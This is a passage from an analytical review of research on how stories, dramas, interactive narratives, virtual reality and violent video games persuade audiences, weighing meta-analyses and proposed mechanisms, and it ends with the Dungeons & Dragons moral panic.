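Dramas commissioned to change their audience had an average effect of 0.233 SD, compared with 0.241 SD for existing films and programs. The existing films include *The Hunger Games*, which researchers used to test whether dystopian films affect support for radical political action.

This does not show that the two kinds of drama are equally persuasive. Researchers mostly tested the commissioned dramas in the field, where effects tend to be smaller, and the existing ones in the laboratory, so the commissioned dramas might have had larger effects under the same conditions. Researchers who test an existing film can also choose outcomes that suit it, while a health agency has to promote vaccination or screening even when people are hard to persuade. The topics differed too, since nearly all the health studies used commissioned dramas and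 nearly all the prejudice studies used existing entertainment.

The result suggests that a story can change people without anyone intending it to. This fits the Brazilian novelas, whose writers kept families small to make plotting easier.

### Stories against plain messages

A drama about cancer screening also tells viewers that screening exists. To isolate the effect of the story, researchers have to compare the drama with a plain message that contains the same information. In one such trial, 774 women in Los Angeles received an 11-minute film about cervical cancer, either a story or an interview with a doctor.

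Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of stories with plain messages. On average, stories did better by 0.231 SD, but the interval runs from −0.133 to 0.595, so they may have no advantage. The estimate is also hard to believe because it is almost the same as the 0.236 SD by which stories beat no message, which would mean that plain messages have practically no effect.

Earlier meta-analyses found a smaller but clearer advantage. Shen and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 25 health studies with 9,330 participants and found that stories did better by 0.12 standard deviations. The advantage was clear for audio and video but not for print. Stories had no advantage in persuading people to stop smoking or drinking.

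*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) used 14 studies that had measured effects both immediately and later. Stories were more persuasive than plain messages by 0.14 SD at first and by 0.16 SD at follow-up, about two months later on average. These figures measure only the gap between the two, so they don't show whether the effects of stories lasted. If a story's effect fell from 0.34 to 0.20 while a plain message's fell from 0.20 to 0.06, the gap would stay at 0.14.

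An advantage of 0.10 to 0.15 SD therefore seems a reasonable guess for the average, but it is a poor guide to any particular story. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed the data from Shen and colleagues and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall. Converted to SD, it runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. A health agency that chooses a story over a leaflet will probably gain a little, but it could easily do worse than with the leaflet. This uncertainty is common in persuasion. Of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, such as whether to use humor, 28 had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses.

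The advantage may depend on the audience and on what the persuader wants to change. *Narratives or not?*, which tested messages about HPV vaccination, suggests that plain messages may work better for people who are not yet ready to act. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, reports that statistics influence beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influence intentions more. Doré and colleagues did not find that pattern in health dramas.

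### Why the published averages differ

| Meta-analysis | What the story competed with | Overall effect (SD) | Effect on behavior (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No message or an unrelated one | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Doré and colleagues | A mixture | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A plain message | 0.23 (could be zero) | 0.14 (could be zero) |
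| Oschatz and Marker | A plain message | 0.14 | 0.15 (at follow-up) |
| Shen and colleagues | A plain message | 0.12 | 0.19 |

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports the largest effects, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, which the table converts to SD. These are three times as large as the effects Shen and colleagues found, mainly because the two teams compared stories with different things. As O'Keefe and Hoeken explain, Braddock and Dillard compared a story with no message at all, while Shen and colleagues compared it with a message that made the same case without a story.

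The same difference appears within a single meta-analysis by Doré and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.60 SD when the comparison group got nothing and 0.19 SD when it got other material. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports the same problem in research on misinformation, where studies whose results favor corrections in story form often compare them with no correction at all.

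A likely reason Braddock and Dillard found larger effects than Rahmani and colleagues is that Rahmani and colleagues could include many recent field experiments from Africa and Asia. The choice of comparison cannot explain the difference, since both compared stories with no message or an unrelated one. Braddock and Dillard's figure for behavior is also very uncertain, because it comes from only five studies with 978 people.

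The average also depends on which studies are included. Doré and colleagues excluded one experiment because its result was so far from the others. It compared clips from *Contagion*, a film about a pandemic, with plain information about influenza. The overall effect is 0.28 SD and clearly above zero without that experiment, but including it lowers the effect to 0.15 SD, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.34. An unusual result is not necessarily a mistake, so the average is less certain than 0.28 suggests.

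Ma and Nan (2025) reviewed 30 such reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives*. They found mixed evidence on whether stories are more persuasive than statistics, but found that stories were more persuasive than the other things they were compared with.

### Drawing an audience

If stories are only slightly more persuasive than plain messages, their main advantage may be that people want to watch them. Suppose a drama and a lecture both move their audiences by 0.15 SD, but 2 million people watch the drama and 50,000 attend the lecture. The drama then has 40 times the total effect. Brazil's novelas fit this explanation, since few Brazilians would have watched evening talks about family size.

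Rahmani and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it. Participants in several of their studies enjoyed the story more than the plain version. However, none of the experiments comparing the two let people decline to watch, so the results cannot show which version people would have chosen at home.

Enjoyment may also do less to attract people who disagree with the message. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* reports two experiments in which people chose between stories and factual texts about refugees. Across both experiments, people with more negative views of refugees leaned slightly toward the factual texts, though only one experiment found this clearly on its own. We would expect the opposite if stories were good at reaching a hostile audience. A soap opera that never announces its subject may reach that audience better than a text that is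 obviously about refugees.

### Gaps in the evidence

Rahmani and colleagues searched until 2020, so their averages leave out several years of experiments. Of the 57 articles they included, 42 report research in the United States. Doré and colleagues searched until January 2024, but only for studies of health, and most of those were American too.

Evidence about behavior is limited throughout this research, and much of it relies on participants' own reports. Only four of the 39 studies in Doré and colleagues' meta-analysis used any objective measure. Unusually, the Nigerian trial of *MTV Shuga* tested for infections.

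Publication bias may also inflate the average. If journals reject small studies that find no effect, the small studies that get published will tend to show large effects. Rahmani and colleagues found no sign of this bias, but Doré and colleagues found signs of it in research on health dramas.

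## How does a story act on its audience?

Researchers have proposed at least six ways in which a story could change people, and they do not yet know how much each contributes. The most popular explanation is absorption, because people who get lost in a story tend to agree with it more. But most studies only measure absorption with a questionnaire, so they cannot tell whether it changed people's minds or whether people who already agreed found the story more gripping. The few experiments that deliberately raised or lowered absorption give the idea modest support. (Two further mechanisms, making a distant event feel close and persuading oneself by playing a part, matter mostly for co-written stories and games.)

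An invented film helps distinguish between the explanations. Maya, a 19-year-old supermarket cashier, quits her job to enlist in the Navy. Her brother tells her she will regret it. She nearly fails basic training, later saves a shipmate from a fire, and comes home to a party that half the town attends. Suppose some viewers leave the cinema more willing to enlist.

### Getting lost in the story

Transportation is absorption in a story that takes up a person's attention, imagery and feelings. The psychologist Richard Gerrig, who introduced the idea in 1993, compared a reader to a traveler who comes home changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned the idea into a theory of persuasion. An absorbed viewer pictures Maya's ship, feels afraid during the fire, and becomes less aware of facts that don't fit the story. The viewer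 then doubts the story less, remembers it almost like a personal experience, and grows fond of Maya, and any of these could make the Navy more attractive. Someone who keeps checking a phone during the film should therefore change less than someone absorbed in it.

To test the theory, Green and Brock wrote a 15-item questionnaire with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." Students read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. In three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, the more absorbed half held beliefs closer to the story's, such as that these attacks are common and that the world is unjust. In the largest experiment, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the other half did, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

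It made little difference whether the researchers labeled the story as fact or fiction. Many students forgot the label, but in a fourth experiment, with a different story, nearly everyone remembered it and the result was the same. Knowing that Maya is invented may do little to stop viewers from learning from her.

The theory's claim that more absorbed people think less about themselves and the real world now looks doubtful. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes a study by Tchernev and colleagues in which they thought more about both. Viewers may well think about their own jobs while Maya quits hers, and that could be part of how the film persuades them.

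### Why the link with absorption proves so little

van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, pooled 132 results from 76 articles. Absorption had a correlation of 0.26 with beliefs that fit the story, 0.31 with intentions and 0.44 with attitudes. A correlation of 0.31 means that people who are one SD more absorbed are, on average, 0.31 SD more inclined to do what the story favors. There was too little data on actual behavior to include it.

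Such correlations could appear even if absorption had no effect. If people who already admire the Navy are more absorbed in Maya's film because they like ships, absorbed viewers will be keener to enlist even if the film changed nobody's mind.

People's existing views and experience affect how absorbed they become in a story. Van Laer and colleagues cite a study in which people who had agreed to donate their organs were more absorbed in television storylines about organ donation than other viewers. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who knew about fraternities or were close to someone gay were more absorbed.

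Green and Brock checked for this problem by asking 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the mall story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, and the more absorbed students changed their beliefs more on two of the topics. This supports the theory, but a study of 50 people can easily miss a moderate correlation. Some students may also have become absorbed because they found the story convincing, rather than the reverse.

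Questionnaires also add bias, because people usually rate their absorption and their opinions within minutes of each other, and a good mood can raise both. Van Laer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 in studies that used Green and Brock's questionnaire and 0.56 in studies that used others. They suspect that mood explains the difference, because most of the studies that used other questionnaires began by asking about positive feelings.

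The averages also depend heavily on which studies are included. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012), an earlier conference version of the 2014 paper, reported that absorption had a correlation of only 0.11 with attitudes and 0.22 with intentions. The 2014 paper included only studies that measured absorption with one of three questionnaires, which may partly explain why its figure for attitudes is four times as high. Neither figure is a good guide to how much absorption matters.

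### Changing absorption on purpose

A better test randomly assigns people to be more or less absorbed in the same story, but this is hard to do. Green and Brock told some readers of the mall story to imagine that they were the victim's older sister, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader. Neither instruction reliably changed absorption. Some students told to look for difficult words said they had been too caught up in the story to do it.

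The word task removed more than half of the effect of a tamer story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and cannot bring themselves to kill each other. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's ideas about loyalty, ordinary readers scored 4.86, those who looked for difficult words scored 4.65, and students who had not read the story scored 4.50.

But people who are looking for difficult words may also take in less of the plot. These students remembered slightly fewer facts, and after Green and Brock adjusted for that, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted for a second measure of comprehension.

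In *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018), 56 people read either a glowing or a harsh review before watching a 23-minute film about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Those who read the glowing review were more absorbed in the film. Their belief that they control their own lives also rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group. A similar measure, confidence in handling difficult situations, rose by an equally small amount in both groups.

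Isberner and colleagues describe the results of other attempts to change absorption as inconsistent. In some experiments absorption did not change, and in others it changed but people's beliefs did not. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (2024) reports mixed results from studies of how immersive displays such as virtual reality affect empathy and persuasion, although such displays ought to help.

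Random assignment can show that a review changed beliefs, but not that it did so by changing absorption. Suppose a harsh review calls Maya's film Navy propaganda. Its readers will probably be less absorbed in the film, but they will also be more suspicious of the Navy. Researchers often use mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. If they measured absorption but not suspicion, they could wrongly attribute the whole effect to absorption. In Isberner and colleagues' experiment, the reviews also changed how strongly people identified with the hero. Identification and absorption were correlated at 0.76, so the study could not separate their effects.

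A more convincing test would vary absorption through several unrelated means, such as bad sound, interruptions and reviews. If beliefs shifted in proportion to absorption each time, absorption would be the most likely cause.

### Seeing through a character's eyes

Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals while following a story. Viewers who identify with Maya want her to pass basic training and feel humiliated when she fails a test. Afterward, they may feel a little more like someone who could enlist. Viewers who identify with her brother could be just as absorbed but should leave less keen on the Navy. This difference could help researchers tell identification from absorption.

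Kaufman and Libby, in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012), studied experience-taking, a strong form of identification in which readers spontaneously take on a character's identity and simulate that character's thoughts, feelings and actions as if they were their own. In one experiment before an election, students read a first-person story about a student. According to PsyPost's *Losing yourself in a fictional character can affect your real life*, 65 percent of those who read about a character from their own university later said they had voted, compared with 29 percent of those who read about a character from a different one.

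That difference is about 0.8 SD, nearly four times the average effect of stories on behavior in randomized experiments, so it probably overstates the real effect. The students reported their own turnout, and those who had read about someone from their own university may have been more embarrassed to admit staying home. The story may also have suggested that students at their university vote, and this perceived norm could affect readers who don't identify with the character. Someone should repeat the experiment with official voting records before anyone relies on the 36-point gap.

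Green and Appel cite several other studies in which identification helped explain changes in attitude. Indirect evidence also suggests that fiction gives people practice in understanding others. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (2018) pooled 14 studies and found that reading fiction improved performance on tests of this skill by about 0.15 SD. But a reader who understands why Maya enlists won't necessarily enlist.

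### Fewer objections

When a recruiter says that Navy life is exciting, a listener can reply that the pay is poor and ships are dangerous. Psychologists call this counterarguing. Maya's film contains no explicit argument to answer, and viewers who stopped to think of objections would enjoy it less. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner observed that people often raise no objections to a story even when it conflicts with what they believe. If stories persuade by reducing counterarguing, the film's advantage over a recruiting speech should be largest among skeptics.

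Green and Brock had trouble measuring counterarguing because readers who listed their thoughts wrote things like "Horrifying," which neither agrees nor disagrees with the story. So they asked 69 students to go back through the mall story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled between ten and eleven.

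The students drew the circles after reading and reporting their beliefs, so the circles show how critical they were on a second look. Noticing false details may also have broken their absorption, rather than absorption keeping them from noticing. Van Laer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between absorption and critical thoughts, the least certain of the links they tested between absorption and people's responses. A direct test would be to prompt randomly chosen viewers to think of objections during the film and see whether the film persuades them less.

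### Learning from what happens to characters

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people learn by watching what happens to others. A viewer sees Maya enlist, remembers how she did it and expects similar rewards. Her success may also raise the viewer's self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action. If the film works this way, a new ending in which the Navy throws Maya out should turn viewers against enlisting, even if the film is just as absorbing.

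In the 1960s, Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than others did. But when he offered them treats for copying it, they could do so about as well as the rest. Punishing the character had discouraged the behavior without preventing the children from learning it. This is a reason to doubt that a drama can safely show a method of suicide by making it look painful.

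Births in Brazil fell most in years after a novela heroine had risen in society, which fits the idea that viewers copy characters who do well. But novelas with successful heroines may also have been more popular or more absorbing.

Isberner and colleagues tested whether stories affect self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own abilities. They gave 77 people three Disney stories each, either about heroines who stand up for themselves, such as Pocahontas, or about passive ones, such as Snow White. On average, confidence did not clearly differ between the two groups. Among people who were highly absorbed in the stories, confidence rose by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale after the stories about strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after those about passive ones. But the absorbed people who got the strong heroines had started lower, at 4.82 against 5.09, and the two groups finished almost level,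 at 5.15 and 5.04. Much of the apparent effect could be low scores drifting back toward the average.

### What other people seem to think

A viewer might leave Maya's film with the same opinion of the Navy but a new belief that the neighbors would respect someone who joined. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck argue that people judge what is normal partly from the behavior of individuals who stand out, and a film's heroine could be one of them. If everyone at school has seen the film, a student may expect classmates to approve more of enlisting and find it easier to mention. If so, the film should have less effect on someone who watches a copy that nobody else will see.

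Paluck's trial in Rwanda is still the best evidence that stories change behavior by changing perceived norms. The Nigerian trial of *MTV Shuga* doesn't support this mechanism, and neither does the average effect of stories on perceived norms, which is near zero. Norms may matter most when many people privately want to act but expect others to disapprove.

### Coming to mind at the right moment

The simplest explanation is that the film makes enlistment easier to think of. A bored cashier who had only considered moving to another shop now thinks of the Navy as well, without having changed their opinion of anything. The effect should be strongest among people already looking for a way out, and it should fade within weeks unless something reminds them. A news report about a cashier who enlisted might work almost as well.

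The *Casualty* episode fits this pattern, since its effect was brief and showed most clearly in viewers' choice of method. People also tend to judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example, which could explain why absorbed readers of the mall story thought stabbings were more common.

Isberner and colleagues also mention an experiment by Appel in which people who had read about a stupid soccer hooligan did worse on a knowledge test. The proposed explanation is that the story brought stupidity to mind, which affected how readers behaved. Results like this deserve caution because other researchers have failed to reproduce many similar findings.

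### What each mechanism needs

Van Laer and colleagues found that people are more absorbed in stories about familiar subjects, but people also have less to learn from these stories. Sailors' families may therefore find Maya's film the most gripping and change the least. In Brazil, too, the novelas probably had the most effect on women who were least familiar with small families. Green and Appel write that personal experience probably increases absorption only when it agrees with the story. A viewer whose sister came home injured from the Navy is likely to watch critically, much as Rwandans who had lived through the genocide rejected some of the lessons of *New Dawn*.

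Similarity to a character should matter most for identification and learning from rewards, because viewers have to believe that what worked for the character could work for them. Births in Brazil fell more among women close to a heroine's age. Absorption may not need similarity, since van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels found that similarity made no difference to it.

One viewing may be enough to learn how to enlist. Repetition should matter more for keeping the idea in mind and for conveying norms, because viewers could see one brave cashier as an exception but a dozen in different series as a trend. Isberner and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to strong or passive heroines could permanently change how much control people feel they have, but their study covered only a single session.

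Knowing that others have seen the story should help only where norms are involved. Taking in a story with others may even weaken the link between absorption and persuasion. *Storytelling in the digital era* (van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2019) reports an average correlation between the two of 0.37 when people took in a story alone and 0.27 when they were with others, and suggests that people in a group hold back their emotions. The comparison is between different studies and doesn't show that stories persuade groups less. Viewers in a full cinema can also hear how everyone else reacts when Maya comes home, which could change their minds however absorbed they are.

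## Does taking part in a story make its influence stronger?

Choosing what a character does next probably doesn't make a story's influence much stronger. Readers who make choices usually feel more in control than readers who get the same story without choices, and sometimes feel closer to the character, but there is little good evidence that they learn more or behave differently. Acting out a part in one's own words may be more persuasive, though the classic experiments on that are small and more than half a century old. Violent video games, by far the most studied kind of interactive fiction, have at most a small effect on aggression.

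### The case for taking part

If the film about Maya, the cashier who joins the Navy, became a game, the player would decide whether she listens to her brother and how hard she trains. Green and Jenkins, in *Interactive narratives* (2014), describe how this control could make a story more powerful. Players can steer Maya toward choices they agree with, which should make it easier to identify with her. They also see the results of their decisions, so they may feel responsible when she fails a test, while someone watching the film would only feel sorry for her. And they can try out a possible version of themselves, such as one who copes well at sea. The US Army presumably hoped for similar effects when it built *America's Army*.

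Acting out a position can also persuade the person doing it. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had some students give a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the position in the talk than the listeners did.

In a 1965 experiment by Janis and Leon Mann, 14 young women who smoked played a patient whose doctor tells her she has lung cancer. Another 12 listened to a recording of one of these sessions. Two weeks later, the women who had played the patient said they had cut down by an average of 10.5 cigarettes a day, compared with 4.8 among the listeners. The design is good because both groups got much the same scene, but only one group took part in it. However, the sample of 26 was very small, and the women reported their own smoking to the researchers who had put them through the scene.

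One explanation for such results is that people who play a part come up with arguments that they personally find convincing. Another is that people feel uncomfortable about having said something they don't believe, and resolve this by starting to believe it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got students to tell someone that a dull task had been fun. Students who received $1 later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who received $20 rated it at −0.05. The students who received $20 had an obvious reason for lying, so they had less need to change their minds. A player who shoots people for points also has an obvious reason, which may be why games seem to lead so few players to act like the hero in real life.

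In most interactive stories, the reader only picks one of two options that somebody else wrote. People who co-write with an AI take a much more active part by arguing a case or improvising a scene. So if studies found no effect of choosing, that would not show that role-playing has none.

### The case against

Choices can interrupt a story, because a reader who has to decide whether a character should answer the phone is thinking about the decision, and perhaps about the person who designed it. *How to help your depressed friend?* (2022), a Dutch study of an interactive story about depression, suggests that choices unrelated to the message may use up attention that readers need to learn from the story.

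Players also try to win. If saving the shipmate earns a medal, a player may focus on finding the fastest route through the smoke, and could learn the ship's layout without changing their opinion of the Navy. Others will do something absurd to see whether the game allows it.

Finally, control lets people avoid whatever might have changed their minds. A player who dislikes the Navy can keep Maya at the supermarket, while a viewer has to watch her enlist and do well. Green and Jenkins see the freedom to shape a story around one's own personality as a strength, but it could also leave people's views unchanged.

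### One story, with and without choices

To find out which side is right, researchers have to keep the story the same and vary only whether the reader makes choices. This is difficult because readers who choose end up with different stories. In *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change*, Steinemann, Iten and colleagues solved this with a "yoked" design, in which each version created by one reader's choices was given to another reader as ordinary text.

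Researchers randomly assigned 634 people to one of two groups. Everyone read about a single parent with three children who loses their home. One group also made eight decisions as they read, such as whether to open a letter at once or wait until the evening. Afterward, participants could give any share of a $1 reward to a housing charity.

Both groups gave about 30 percent. The estimated effect of choosing was one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −5 to 7 points. Readers who chose felt more responsible for what happened, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not identify more with the parent or find the story more meaningful.

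Identifying with the parent did not lead people to give more either. Those who identified more gave slightly less, apparently because many had been in a similar situation. The 148 people who said they had been through one identified more with the parent but donated less, perhaps because they needed the money.

Steinemann had found the opposite in an earlier experiment about a refugee in Darfur. People who played a game or read an interactive text gave more of their reward to charity than people who watched a video or read an ordinary text. But Steinemann and colleagues write that the earlier study had too few participants, which can exaggerate effects, and its versions were less closely matched.

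They also suggest that choices may matter only when they have serious consequences, which would reconcile the two results. In the Darfur game, a wrong decision could get the character captured by a militia, and most players lost. In the story about homelessness, opening the letter late leaves the family one day less to pack, and a friend always takes them in at the end. This explanation is plausible, but players who lose also see a sadder story, and that could account for the difference instead. Showing each player's game to somebody else as a film would test this. Until someone does that, the larger study deserves more weight, particularly because its researchers registered their main analysis in advance.

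### Choices that change nothing

*Eliciting Behavior From Interactive Narratives* (Dillman Carpentier, Rogers and Barnard, 2015) reports more encouraging results from choices that barely affected the plot. In the first experiment, 121 young adults at an American college read about a school leaver who wants to become an actor. Half clicked five times to continue, while the other half chose between two options at the same five points, such as flying to New York or to Hollywood. Whatever readers chose, the character helped a stranger at the airport and gave money to a young street musician.

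Readers could then leave, or stay for another task and visit a website where their clicks would make sponsors give to charity. Making choices nearly tripled the odds of staying. Since half of the whole group stayed, that means roughly 63 percent of those who made choices stayed, compared with 37 percent of those who didn't.

The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment. The odds were 1.9 times as high with 149 students and an unhappy ending, and 1.3 times as high with 260 students and a story about an exam. Chance could explain either result. These figures leave out an indirect influence that the researchers found in the later experiments. Readers who chose felt more connected to the character, and those who felt more connected were more likely to stay.

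I don't find that indirect effect very convincing. The measure of connection included questions about having control over the character and feeling responsible for them. Readers who had just made the character's decisions would score higher on these questions whether or not they cared more. The study also didn't randomly assign how connected readers felt, so kindness or patience might explain why a student both warmed to the character and stayed for the charity.

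### Learning about depression

The story in *How to help your depressed friend?* follows Sofie, a young woman with depression. In the first experiment, 73 people read it with five choices, 68 read it without choices, and 75 took the knowledge test without reading it. The choices had little effect on the plot. For example, if the reader chooses to ignore a friend at the door, Sofie hesitates and then opens the door anyway.

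People who read the plain story answered 9.2 of 12 questions correctly, compared with 9.0 for those who read the interactive version and 6.6 for those who read no story. The story taught people a good deal, but making choices did not teach them more. Readers who made choices felt more in control, but they did not identify more with Sofie, become more absorbed or enjoy the experience more.

The researchers then rewrote the story to give the choices consequences. The reader now plays Sofie's friend Mark, who learns how to talk to her as the plot unfolds. When Sofie makes a joke about suicide, the reader can ignore it or bring it up. A bad decision can end with her refusing to seek help.

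This second experiment had 155 participants. Again the choices did not improve knowledge, with average scores of 10.1 for the interactive story, 10.4 for the plain one and 7.3 for no story. But this time readers who made choices identified more with Mark, were more absorbed, and were more likely to say that the story had made them question how they normally act. Each of these differences was a little over 0.4 SD.

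That fits the idea that choices need consequences, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers recruited the readers of the plain story after seeing which path most people had chosen, so readers were not randomly assigned to a version. About three quarters of the interactive readers had made only the helpful choices, and nobody had reached an unhappy ending. A reader who already knows how to treat a depressed friend may enjoy being right without changing. The researchers also did not check whether anyone later talked to a friend differently.

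### Indirect effects

A study by Oh, Lim and Hwang tested an interactive story about obesity in the United States on 134 people. The interactive version made readers feel more strongly that the story was responding to them. Readers who felt this were more absorbed, and more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's. Only the first of these links comes directly from random assignment. The link between absorption and beliefs is a correlation, so it doesn't show that absorption changed what readers believed.

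An experiment with a hunting simulation shows why an indirect effect is not enough. Sah and Peng, in *How does interactivity in a video game render people susceptible?* (2019), had 111 students either play the game for about 15 minutes or watch a recording of someone else playing. In what looked like a separate study, the students then read an invented news article that said hunting either damages the heart or sharpens the mind.

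The theory was that players would think of hunting as concrete actions, such as crawling and aiming, which would make them more open to new ideas about what hunting means. One of two measures supported this. Players used more concrete language to describe the game, and people who used concrete language agreed more with the article. But overall, players agreed with it slightly less than watchers did, by 0.14 points (interval −0.57 to 0.29). If playing does make people easier to persuade by making them think concretely, something else about playing may cancel out that effect.

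*First-Person Narratives* (Ball, 2020) reports a similar chain for a virtual-reality nature game. About half of the 173 students could grow plants for the animals. Students who felt they could influence the story were more absorbed, and the more absorbed students cared more about the environment. Feeling in control of the technology had no such link with absorption. The distinction is useful for designers, but it rests on correlations between questionnaire answers.

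### Virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset makes people feel that they are inside a scene, even if all they can do there is turn their heads. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* pooled 25 comparisons of stories in more and less immersive settings. The more immersive settings greatly increased the feeling of being there, but increased empathy and persuasion only slightly. Absorption did not clearly rise, though only four comparisons included a measure of it.

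A larger review found bigger effects on feelings than on actions. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined 85 studies in which people wore headsets for an experience about a vulnerable group, such as refugees. The average effect was 0.44 SD in the 66 studies from earlier reviews and 0.36 SD in 19 newer ones. The average was 0.48 SD for empathy and 0.47 SD for intentions, but only 0.14 SD for behavior. Nine studies measured behavior, mostly through donations.

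Even these averages probably overstate what headsets add. Fewer than half of the studies compared a headset with something less immersive, and the review included only responses measured immediately after the experience. Most participants were students. Among the general public, the average effect was 0.29 SD and could have been zero.

The review also allows a rough test of whether becoming the character strengthens the effect. In some productions the viewer stands beside a person and listens to their story, and in others the viewer inhabits that person's body. The average effect was 0.53 SD when viewers stood beside the person and 0.40 SD when they inhabited the person's body, a difference that could be due to chance. For intentions the gap was much wider, at 0.72 SD beside the person and 0.01 SD in their body. But many of the productions in which viewers only watched were about refugee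 children, who attract sympathy easily, so the subject may explain more of the difference than the viewpoint does.

### Violent video games

If taking part in fiction strongly changed behavior, the effect should appear in players of violent games, who spend hundreds of hours shooting people and are rewarded for it. Researchers have studied these games for decades, usually by comparing them with peaceful ones. That comparison tests whether interactive fiction affects people, but not whether it affects them more than a film would.

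A small Dutch experiment by Hanneke Polman and colleagues compared playing a violent game with watching it. Among the 57 children, aged 10 to 13, boys who played behaved more aggressively at school afterward than boys who only watched. Girls showed no such difference. Each group had so few boys that the result is little more than a reason to repeat the experiment.

The best-known evidence of harm from violent games is a 2010 meta-analysis by Craig Anderson and colleagues, which covered more than 130,000 participants. In the experiments they considered best, playing a violent game correlated with aggressive behavior at 0.21, equivalent to about 0.43 standard deviations. That is twice the average effect on behavior in the experiments on films and broadcasts.

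Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2017 and found strong signs that experiments that found no effect had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the effect of violent games on aggressive behavior in experiments was very small. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated most highly showed the clearest signs of bias.

Hilgard's team also ran a better-controlled experiment. Violent and peaceful games often differ in speed and difficulty, so a violent game might make players aggressive because it is frustrating, not because it is violent. The researchers therefore made versions of a single shooting game that varied in violence and difficulty, and assigned 275 male students to them. Neither violence nor difficulty affected how aggressively the students behaved when someone provoked them.

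Laboratory studies typically measure aggression in odd ways, such as asking participants to choose how loud a noise to play to a stranger or how much hot sauce to serve someone who dislikes it. The noise test is also easy to abuse, because a researcher can score it by the volume, the duration, the first blast or an average of many. Malte Elson has counted more than 150 ways of scoring it in about 130 publications. A researcher who tries several and reports only the one that shows an effect can report an effect that doesn't exist.

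Simone Kühn and colleagues ran a longer trial that assigned 90 adults to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful life simulation *The Sims 3*, or no game. After two months of daily play, the groups did not differ significantly in aggression, empathy or any of the many other outcomes measured. This is evidence against large effects, but with about 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 SD or more. Adults may also be less impressionable than children.

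Studies that follow children for months or years are better at finding small effects. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants aged 9 to 19. Children who played violent games more became slightly more physically aggressive, even after accounting for how aggressive they had been at the start. The standardized effect was about 0.11, and about 0.08 after further adjustments. Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 such studies in 2020 and found a correlation of 0.06.

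The two teams found nearly the same correlation, 0.06 to 0.08, but drew opposite conclusions. Prescott's team saw evidence that violent games increase aggression. Drummond's team considered the link too small to matter, and noted that better studies tended to find smaller effects. A correlation of this size accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in aggression between children. It could still matter if millions of children play and all become slightly more aggressive. But the games may not be the cause, since impulsive children and children with less supervision may both play more violent games and get into more fights.

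The way researchers measure violent gaming and aggression seems to affect whether they find a link. When teenagers answer the questions about both, those who like to seem tough may exaggerate both. In a preregistered study, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 what they had been playing, but took the amount of violence from the games' official age ratings and asked parents or other carers about the teenagers' aggression. Teenagers who had played more violent games were no more aggressive.

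I think the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a very small correlation is causal and how much to worry if it is. The American Psychological Association took a middle position in 2020, saying that violent games have a small, reliable link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there is not enough evidence to blame them for violence.

### The panic over Dungeons & Dragons

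*Dungeons & Dragons*, which first appeared in 1974, is much closer to acting than a shooting game is. Players sit around a table, speak as their characters and make up the story together, often for years.

In 1979, James Dallas Egbert III, a 16-year-old student at Michigan State University, disappeared. A private detective suggested that he had got lost while acting out the game in tunnels under the campus, and newspapers spread the story. Egbert had in fact run away, and he was found alive weeks later. He killed himself the following year. The detective later wrote about Egbert's depression, his loneliness and the pressure on him to succeed, all of which can be explained without the game.

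Patricia Pulling blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son Irving's suicide in 1982 and founded a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons. Courts dismissed her lawsuits. By 1985, campaigners were linking the game to 28 murders and suicides.

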